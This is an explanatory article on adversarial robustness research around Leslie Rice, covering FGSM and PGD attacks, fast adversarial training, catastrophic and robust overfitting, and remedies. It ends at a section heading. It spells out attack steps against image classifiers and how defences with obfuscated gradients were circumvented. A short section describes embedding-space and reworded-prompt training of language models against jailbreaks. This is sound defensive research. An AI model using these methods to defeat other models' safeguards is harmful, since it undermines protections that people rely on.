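# Leslie Rice on robust overfitting and fast adversarial training

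## Leslie Rice's research and how adversarial training works

Leslie Rice is a machine learning researcher who worked at Carnegie Mellon University on making image classifiers robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on altered images generated anew at each step. Between 2020 and 2023, Rice wrote or co-wrote four conference papers on robustness. They cover a faster form of adversarial training, the harm caused by training too long, a measure of robustness between random noise and the worst case, and a way to guarantee robustness using off-the-shelf models.

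### Career and publications

Rice was in Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department and wrote both 2020 papers with Eric Wong, then a doctoral student in the university's Machine Learning Department, and Zico Kolter, Wong's advisor. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that an attack that takes very little computation is enough for adversarial training if it starts from a random point. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks become less robust on new images when training goes on too long. Both papers mark Rice and Wong as equal contributors, and Wong (2025) also stars both names in his *Curriculum Vitae*. Wong (2020), in the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, thanks Rice and another collaborator, Ezra Winston, for "trusting me to lead and direct the research" on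 several projects, which he does not name there.

Rice was first author of *Robustness between the worst and average case*, the 2021 paper on measuring robustness, written with Bair and colleagues. On *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, the 2023 paper on robustness guarantees, Rice was fourth of six authors, after Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham. ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, also lists two workshop papers from 2021 on its page *Rice, Leslie*. One uses random cropping to certify classifiers against adversarial patches, and the other concerns making already trained classifiers more robust. Kolter is the last author on all six papers. A bibliography page, *Leslie Rice*, adds a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Methods for robust training and evaluation of deep neural networks*, and a 2017 paper on matrix multiplication that may be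 by a different Leslie Rice.

The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research centre of the German engineering company, paid for part of this work. Rice and colleagues acknowledge a grant from it for Rice, Anna Bair and Huan Zhang. Kolter was also the centre's chief scientist of AI research and, in the older biography *Zico Kolter*, credits it with funding much of the group's research. On a newer page, Kolter, now director of the Machine Learning Department, says much of the group's work aims to make deep learning more robust and safer. Searches found no homepage or later post for Rice, and no public statement by Rice on AI risk or policy.

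### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that noise too faint for a person to see could make deep networks badly mislabel images. This noise is computed for a particular image and network, and almost any other noise of the same size would leave the label unchanged.

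A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. The 2020 papers mostly use the l-infinity norm, which measures a change by the largest shift in any single pixel value. The attacker may choose any change δ whose l-infinity norm is at most some limit ε. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. This lets the attacker shift every pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 each on a scale from 0 to 255.

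Rice and colleagues also test the l2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, with a limit of 128/255, or about 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255, as the l-infinity limit allows, gives a change of length 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. But the l2 limit allows an attacker to move a single value halfway across its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. A network that resists one kind of attacker can therefore fail against the other. Many ordinary changes, such as rotating a photograph by a few degrees, alter many pixel values by too much to fit within either limit, and other researchers have built separate threat models for rotations, weather and lighting.

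Wong and colleagues observe early in *Fast is better than free* that applications focused on safety and security have to be concerned with inputs that someone has altered to fool the model. Ordinary test accuracy is of little help there because it is an average over unaltered images, while an attacker looks for inputs the model gets wrong. In *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, a research statement, Wong raises the broader worry that deployed systems meet changing conditions, and that models that excel in the setting they were trained on often struggle elsewhere. Rice and colleagues say less about uses and describe adversarial training simply as a method for hardening classifiers against attack. Although safety motivates this research, the 2020 experiments use standard image collections and no deployed systems.

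### The training objective and the one-step attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make the loss small on the training images. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. Adversarial training keeps this scheme and changes what counts as the loss on an image, which becomes the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

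min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here f is the network, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label and Δ is the threat model. For each image, the inner maximization finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these worst losses. The search for δ has to start again at every step because the most damaging change depends on the current weights. Adversarial images made once, before training, would soon be out of date.

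The inner maximum is the hard part because a deep network's loss varies irregularly with δ, and no formula gives its highest point. In practice, people approximate the worst δ with the one an attack finds, then update the weights using it.

The oldest such stand-in is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x), y ) )

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. If these rates were constant over the whole allowed range, the total rise in loss would be the sum of each rate times the shift in its pixel value. Because the l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, an attacker would then maximize the loss by shifting every value by the full ε, up where the rate is positive and down where it is negative. The formula computes this shift using a single gradient.

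A classifier with two inputs might compute the score 2x₁ − 3x₂, where a positive score means the correct label. The input (0.5, 0.2) scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier labels it correctly. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the worst change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The altered input (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the label flips. A random change within the same limits would flip the label only about once in 48 tries.

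The effect grows with the number of inputs. For any linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, the largest possible loss of margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had a weight of only 0.01, an attacker with ε = 8/255 could move the score by almost 1 while changing each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

FGSM finds the exact worst change in the two-input example because the model is linear. The gradient has the same signs everywhere in the square, so the direction computed at the start is still right at the end of the step. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. A few 255ths away, the loss may already be falling in a direction where it had been rising, so one full-sized step can overshoot a peak or miss a much higher one nearby.

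### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by looking at the gradient again after each small move. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack for adversarial training in 2017. Against the l-infinity threat model it works as follows:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image as currently altered.
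3. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any entry that has gone above ε or below −ε.
5. Repeat from the second step until N steps are done.

The training program then updates the weights once, using the image plus the final δ, and goes on to the next batch. Rice and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Four steps are enough to move δ from the centre of the allowed range to its edge, which leaves six for changing direction.

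A longer search finds more adversarial examples, so researchers testing a finished network often run PGD from several random starting points and count the network as failing on an image if any run succeeds. Wong and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 models with 50 steps from each of ten starting points, or 500 gradient computations per image. That much computation would be impractical during training, where every image is attacked again in each epoch (one pass through the training data). A thorough search also matters less in training, because the attacks only have to be good enough for the network to learn from, whereas a test has to find the failures that a determined attacker would find.

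### Why so many defences failed

Rice and colleagues call the share of test images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack its robust error, and the share it gets wrong on clean images its standard error. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under attack. Measured robust error is a lower limit on the true worst-case figure, because an attack can miss changes to an image that would cause an error. One of the networks that Rice and colleagues trained had a robust error of 42.3% under the 20-step PGD test from earlier work and 43.2% under their own, slightly more effective implementation.

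The correction was far larger for many published defences. FGSM adversarial training was one of the early failures. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues attacked with several smaller FGSM steps instead of one large one, and networks trained against the single step were not robust to this. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, seemed to work until Carlini and David Wagner designed stronger attacks for it. They also defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Another group argued in 2017 that adversarial examples posed little threat to self-driving cars, because a camera sees an object from changing distances and angles and the attack would stop working as the view changed. Anish Athalye and colleagues then made adversarial objects that worked across viewpoints.

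In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many defences shared a weakness, which they named obfuscated gradients. FGSM and PGD both need a usable gradient. If a defence adds a step before the network that breaks the gradient, for example by turning continuous pixel values into coarse on-off codes, these attacks fail and the model appears highly robust. But changes to the image that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation, which restores a usable gradient. This method defeated thermometer encoding, which uses such codes, and several defences that clean up the image before classifying it.

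One response was to look for certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no allowed change to the input alters the model's answer, instead of relying on attacks. According to Wong and colleagues, these guarantees still fell short in early 2020 of the robustness that adversarial training showed in tests. PGD adversarial training had no such guarantee, but it had withstood the attacks that defeated other methods, so the 2020 papers use it as their standard of comparison.

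PGD training was slow. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image, to update the weights. PGD training computes N gradients to build the attack and one more for the update, so it takes roughly N times as long. With ten attack steps, for example, each image needs eleven gradients. Wong and colleagues complain that this had slowed research on robustness, because it was hard to scale the method to much larger networks or to try out new ideas quickly. FGSM training needs only two gradients per image, one for the attack and one for the update, which made the discarded method worth reconsidering.

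## Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

In 2019, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues cut the computation needed for adversarial training to about that of ordinary training, in *Adversarial Training for Free!* Wong and colleagues then tried to reduce it further in *Fast is better than free*.

### "Free" adversarial training

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients, so each pass updates the network and moves the attack by one step. A single step per image makes a poor attack, so they train on the same batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. The final attack on one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

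With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes and gave 46.33% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Training with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and gave 45.53%. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and gave no robustness, though its accuracy on clean images was 95.01%, compared with 85.96% with m = 8. The method also made it feasible to train on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in about two days on four graphics processors, whereas an earlier project had used 128.

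Wong and colleagues noted that the leftover attack was made for different images, so there was little reason to expect it to suit the new ones. They guessed that free training worked mainly because its attacks started from a nonzero perturbation.

### One step from a random start

Their own method tests that guess directly. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Set every entry of δ to a random value between −ε and ε.
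2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every entry by α = 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any entry that has gone above ε or below −ε.
5. Update the weights using x + δ.

With ε = 8/255, the step is 10/255. An entry that starts at −5/255 and moves up ends at 5/255, inside the limit. One that starts at 3/255 reaches 13/255 and is clipped to 8/255. On average, five entries in eight finish at the limit. A step of 16/255 would put all of them there.

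Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, but with a narrower range of starting points and a different step size, and their networks did not withstand full PGD. The choice of start and step turns out to matter a great deal, as the CIFAR-10 results of Wong and colleagues show:

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
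| Attack from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both networks with no robustness had higher clean accuracy than the most robust one, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no warning.

Training on a weak attack could still leave weaknesses that a PGD test misses. To check, Wong and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed their exact robustness with mixed-integer linear programming, which writes the network as a system of constraints and determines whether any allowed change would alter the label. At ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Both networks had been trained at ε = 0.3, where the exact calculation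 was too large to finish. PGD tests at ε = 0.3 gave 88.77% and 89.90%, respectively. The result rules out hidden weaknesses at ε = 0.1, but only for a very small network on an easy task.

### Where the speed came from

The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training on one GPU. Much of that speed came from two techniques that had worked well in DAWNBench, a competition for fast training.

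A cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic both speed up training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In the cyclic schedule, it rises linearly from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero, and networks trained this way need tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations using numbers with fewer bits, which newer graphics processors handle faster.

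These techniques also speed up PGD training. With both, FGSM training reached 45% in 6.34 minutes, PGD training in 17.49 and free training in 17.44. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, so PGD training became about 284 times faster, partly because the original code trains a wider network. Switching from PGD to FGSM, a weaker attack, made training another 2.8 times faster.

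Wong and colleagues also say that FGSM training with a random start is "as effective" as PGD training. This holds against the published PGD figure of 45.80% robust accuracy, which came from a weaker test, but not against their own PGD run with the same speed-ups. That run reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the best FGSM run reached 46.06% in 12 minutes, with clean accuracy only about one point higher.

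On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 43.43% robust accuracy, while free training took 52 hours and reached 43.28%. Some of the time gap came from engineering, since the FGSM run used mixed precision and started on smaller images. Mixed precision alone cuts free training to 39 hours. Free training had 3.5 points higher clean accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 5 points higher at 4/255.

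### The collapse and its first explanation

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network remains robust to FGSM. (Robust overfitting, the subject of the next section, is gradual and also affects PGD training.) Some learning rate schedules and longer training make the collapse more likely. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training and stopped when it fell. With this early stopping, robust accuracy was 38.86% with the zero start and 40.38% with the oversized step, but clean accuracy was only about 71%.

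Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that the training examples have to span the full range of allowed perturbations. FGSM from a zero start changes each pixel value by the full ε or not at all, so training never includes the changes in between. When ε is 8/255, a step of 16/255 has the same problem from any starting point.

Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested whether the collapse was caused by a lack of pixel changes smaller than ε. They ran PGD training but pushed every finished attack out to the corners of the allowed set, so that each pixel value changed by exactly ε. Under that explanation, these networks should have collapsed too, but they reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

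Their own explanation is that the random start helps by making the change to the image smaller. After a random start and clipping, the average change is only as long as one that shifts every pixel value by about 7/255, and FGSM's linear estimate of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a smaller step should then do just as well, and it did. A zero start with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% for the random start. The random start only extended the range in which FGSM training works from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

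### Local linearity and GradAlign

To follow the collapse as it happened, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far the gradient changes direction within the allowed set:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓ ℓ(x), ∇ₓ ℓ(x + η) )

Here η is a random change within the limit. The value is 1 if the loss is linear around the image and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In one FGSM run, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. In the same epoch, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. By then the gradient at the image was no longer a useful guide to the loss a few 255ths away. FGSM had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was training on images that were no longer hard for it.

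The same thing happened in a network with one layer and only four filters. One had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The authors could not find a filter like this in deep networks, so they looked for a general remedy.

The remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments at limits as high as 32/255. But because the penalty depends on a gradient, training has to differentiate that gradient, which makes it about three times as slow as FGSM training. It requires roughly as much gradient computation as five-step PGD, so much of FGSM's speed advantage is lost. GradAlign may also be unreliable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran it three times at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind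 Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), and it collapsed every time.

### Fixed steps and larger noise

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attributed catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the step. They tested 100 points along the line from each image to its FGSM example. After a collapse, the network classified many images correctly at both ends of the line but wrongly somewhere in between. It had learned to classify correctly at the one distance used in training, and PGD's shorter steps could reach the misclassified points before that distance. In one long run, these points appeared at epoch 22 as robustness collapsed, and robustness returned when they disappeared. They reappeared after about epoch 72, and the network never recovered.

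They fix this by checking several points along the line and training on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. Each check requires a forward pass but no extra gradient computation.

N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, draws the starting noise from a range wider than ε and drops the clipping, so some pixel values change by more than ε. It takes about as much computation as FGSM with a random start and is more stable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that smaller changes are what prevent collapse, but it fits the view that the step length should vary during training.

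Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, take up that view. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes and found that accuracy dropped sharply at some, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. Their method therefore varies the step. It compares the gradient used for the attack with the one at the attacked image, which the weight update already computes on its way back through the network. From the comparison it keeps a running score v, which is near 1 when the loss is close to linear, and sets the largest step for the next batch:

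α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and α*. At ε = 8/255, a score above about 0.68 sets α* to its maximum of 16/255, and a score of zero cuts it to about 5/255. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum almost throughout training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, it kept adjusting, and SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere, so a method may look stable on CIFAR-10 because of the dataset.

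### Shortcuts and drifting weights

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that makes a network give a particular answer whenever it appears. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change can carry information about the label. In their account, a collapsed network uses this information to predict the label and neglects the image. When they added a penalty against patterns shared by all the attacks on one class, the final robust accuracy of FGSM training at 16/255 rose from zero to 21.00% against PGD.

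They also found that collapsed networks have a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept all three of their runs stable, with a final robust accuracy of 22.70%. These remedies are useful, but their success is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because penalties based on quite different explanations also prevent collapse. One epoch of training on clean images could also restore a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to come back.

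Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training does not correct catastrophic overfitting once it starts. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM, saving its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because training follows the loss, almost nothing pushed the weights back.

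This suggested resetting the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan had to combine it with penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with these penalties collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with both collapsed, although only one of them needed the reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

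### How the methods compare in 2026

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and data differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a selection of their results is:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
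|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| "Free" training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |

NuAT, the best fast method here, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It comes within half a point of PGD's robust accuracy in less than half the training time. Pan's later method with resets reached 50.45%. FGSM with a random start is more than seven points behind PGD, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs.

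The table makes the weaker methods look safer than they are because Pan and Yao score each network at the point in training where it did best on held-out images. This is why FGSM from a zero start gets 37.28% rather than zero. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT fell to 14.41%, while PGD with averaging reached 26.90% and LIET, a fast method by Pan, Yao and others, reached 26.64%.

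### From images to language models

Researchers working on language models had a new reason to want rough attacks that add little compute to training. Text is made of separate words and word pieces, so an attacker cannot nudge it along a gradient as with pixels. Finding a prompt that gets past a model's safety training usually takes a long search, and repeating that search at every training step takes a great deal of compute.

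In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A language model first converts each word piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed slightly. The researchers used gradients to find changes to the embeddings that made harmful answers more likely, and trained the models to refuse anyway. They also trained on ordinary requests to keep the models useful. In tests on five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, this made the models considerably more resistant to attacks written in text, even though the training had not included those attacks.

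Later tests showed limits to that transfer. In *MixAT* (2025), Csaba Dékány and colleagues ran a range of text attacks against each model and counted a harmful request as a failure if any attack succeeded. Earlier defences failed on more than half of the requests by this stricter measure. Dékány and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of reworded harmful prompts and embedding changes. This brought the failure rate below 20% and took about as much compute as training on embedding changes alone.

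## Robust overfitting and early stopping

People usually train ordinary deep networks until the loss stops falling. Even if a network fits every training image perfectly, its error on new images tends to keep falling or level off. Rice and colleagues found that training this long causes significant harm, which they named robust overfitting, in adversarial training, even when the training uses a strong attack such as PGD.

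### How robustness decays

In their main CIFAR-10 run, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Robust test error falls sharply just after the first drop, to 43.2%. It then climbs, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error keeps falling. Clean test error falls slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the overfitting can't be detected from clean accuracy.

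The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
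| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure is the most striking but the least precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a public robust model that had 66.4% robust error. The error fell to 62.7% before rising, and its standard deviation over the last five epochs was almost nine percentage points. An l2 model's robust error rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, but the paper gives three different values for that model's l2 limit.

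In robust overfitting, the decline in robustness is measurable only on images outside the training set. The network still resists the attack used in training on the training images, so a PGD test on those images can detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

One-step training can suffer from both catastrophic and robust overfitting. On the long schedule, FGSM training with the recommended step of 10/255 eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A 50-epoch run with the cyclic schedule finished at 53.2%, about the same as the long run's best result. The short schedules in *Fast is better than free* may therefore have helped robustness as well as speed, although Rice and colleagues warn that the number of epochs needs careful tuning.

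### Early stopping against TRADES

The simplest response is to save the network at its best epoch and use that version. Rice and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing PGD training with TRADES, a leading method from 2019. TRADES minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of the same image. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance.

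With the same network architecture and the same 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 42.3%. TRADES also got worse when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, finishing at 50.6%. The public TRADES code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate first drops. That is close to the best time to stop, so the published TRADES result already benefited from early stopping.

Rice and colleagues tested PGD training and TRADES with their own, slightly stronger attack. At their best checkpoints, PGD had 43.2% robust error and TRADES had 45.0%. At the end of training, TRADES had the lower error, 50.6% against 51.4% for PGD. The choice of epoch therefore changed the error several times more than the choice of method did. The paper reports the spread across the last epochs of a run, not across repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

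Rice and coauthors also draw a broader conclusion, that early stopping can match "virtually all" recent gains over PGD training. The evidence for this is weaker, because they list several newer algorithms but retrained only TRADES, and their argument depends on TRADES having been the strongest.

These comparisons are flawed because the best checkpoint was chosen by its error on the test images, so that error is no longer a fair estimate of its error on new images. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used those to choose the checkpoint. For a ResNet-18, a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had 46.9% robust error on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the one chosen on the test images. An error rate measured on 1,000 images is uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is small compared with the roughly eight-point rise in robust error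 from overfitting. They urged others to use held-out images too, but many later papers still report the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

### Schedules, network size and standard remedies

Robustness starts to decay right after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tested whether the schedule was the cause. They tried a gradual staircase over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve and a cyclic schedule. Robust error eventually rose under all of them, and none reached as low an error as the sudden drop did. Using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the sudden drop cut the best error from 46.7% to 46.0%. On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, robustness decayed before any drop. This suggests that the decay depends on a low learning rate rather than on the drop itself.

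In ordinary training, test error often shows double descent. As networks get larger, it falls, rises for a while and then falls again, which is a common explanation for why very large networks do not overfit. Rice and colleagues found the same curve for robust error when they varied the width of a 28-layer network. Beyond a width factor of 5, robust error kept falling as width increased. The widest network, with a factor of 20, had 41.8% robust error at its best and 48.8% at the end of training, compared with 43.2% and 51.4% for the usual factor of 10. Even the widest network was thus seven points worse at the end than at its best. Double descent does not explain this robust overfitting, because more width and more epochs both let a network fit its training data more closely, but only extra epochs made it less robust.

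They then tested standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. The l1 and l2 penalties discourage large weights. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last remedy uses an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled photographs, then adds them to the training data.

| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error |
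|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| l1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| l2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(In the preprint, the main table misprints the l2 gap as 55.2 points. It should be 8.8. An appendix table gives the final l2 error as 51.4%, which does not fit that gap.)

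None of these methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties strong enough to stop the decay left the network unable to fit even its training data well. Mixup slowed the decay but ended with a higher clean error, 23.3% compared with 18.2% for early stopping.

Extra images gave the only clear gain, and only when combined with early stopping. Robust error in that run varied across a range of almost ten points rather than climbing steadily, even after the training error had levelled off. As a result, an average late checkpoint was no better than plain early stopping, while the best one was more than six points better.

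### Flat and sharp minima

The finding that almost nothing beats early stopping did not hold for long. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how the adversarial loss changes when the network's weights move slightly. In their CIFAR-10 run, moving the weights in a random direction barely changed the loss until epoch 103, which produced the most robust checkpoint. After that, the same movement raised the loss more and more as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

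They turned this observation into a training method, which looks for weights that still work when something disturbs them:

min over w of [ max over v of ρ(w + v) ]

Here w stands for the weights, ρ is the adversarial loss and v is a small change to the weights. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Build PGD attacks on the images.
2. Find the change v that most raises the loss over the whole batch, with its size in each layer limited to a small fraction of the layer's weights, such as 0.5%.
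3. Compute the gradient with v in place, update the weights, then take v away again.

This adds about 8% to the training time. On a ResNet-18, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.79% to 55.39%, and the final robust accuracy rose from 44.44% to 54.73%. The final network was about two points better than the early-stopped one from plain PGD training. Wu and colleagues also reran the l1, l2, cutout and mixup experiments with Rice and colleagues' best settings, and again none of them beat early stopping.

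In their results, the network classifies only about 60% of attacked training images correctly when early stopping halts training, compared with more than 80% if training runs to the end. Early stopping therefore keeps the gap between training and test accuracy small partly by preventing the network from fitting the training images more closely.

Weight perturbation does not fully remove robust overfitting. On SVHN, robust accuracy still fell from 59.12% to 55.87% by the end of training. Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, conclude that early stopping is still necessary with this method. They also point out that Wu and colleagues judged flatness only from plots.

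### Labels that are too certain

Robust overfitting may also come from the labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that standard "one-hot" labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and every other class zero, are wrong for some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat already lies near the boundary between cat and dog, an attack can push it to a point where full confidence in "cat" is unwarranted. Late in training, the network memorizes these hard cases anyway and becomes less robust on new images.

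They offer two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting did not occur with a small attack limit, where one-hot labels remain reasonable. Two networks trained separately also largely agreed on which training images were hard. For more than nine in ten pairs of images, both ranked the same image as harder. This agreement shows that hardness is a property of the images rather than of one training run, but it does not show that memorizing the hard images causes the decay.

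Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalizes predictions that are far from it. This limits how quickly the network becomes fully confident about hard images late in training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, had already combined two forms of smoothing. The first is knowledge distillation, in which the network learns from the probabilities that a previously trained "teacher" network gives as well as from the labels. The second averages the weights over many training steps. Dong and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack:

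| Training method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| PGD with slightly softened labels | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |

The final networks in the last two rows beat even the best checkpoint of plain PGD training. This is strong evidence against the 2020 finding, because the final networks were not selected using the test images. Softening every label by the same amount helped much less than learning how uncertain each image's label should be.

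Weight averaging helps less on its own than when another method also limits robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the robustness of averaged weights also declines after the learning rate drops. Cutout and mixup, which Rice and colleagues had tested without averaging, did improve robustness when combined with it. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the benefit of averaging also depends heavily on when it starts and how quickly old weights lose influence, and that well-tuned distillation can be enough without it.

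### Features shared between classes

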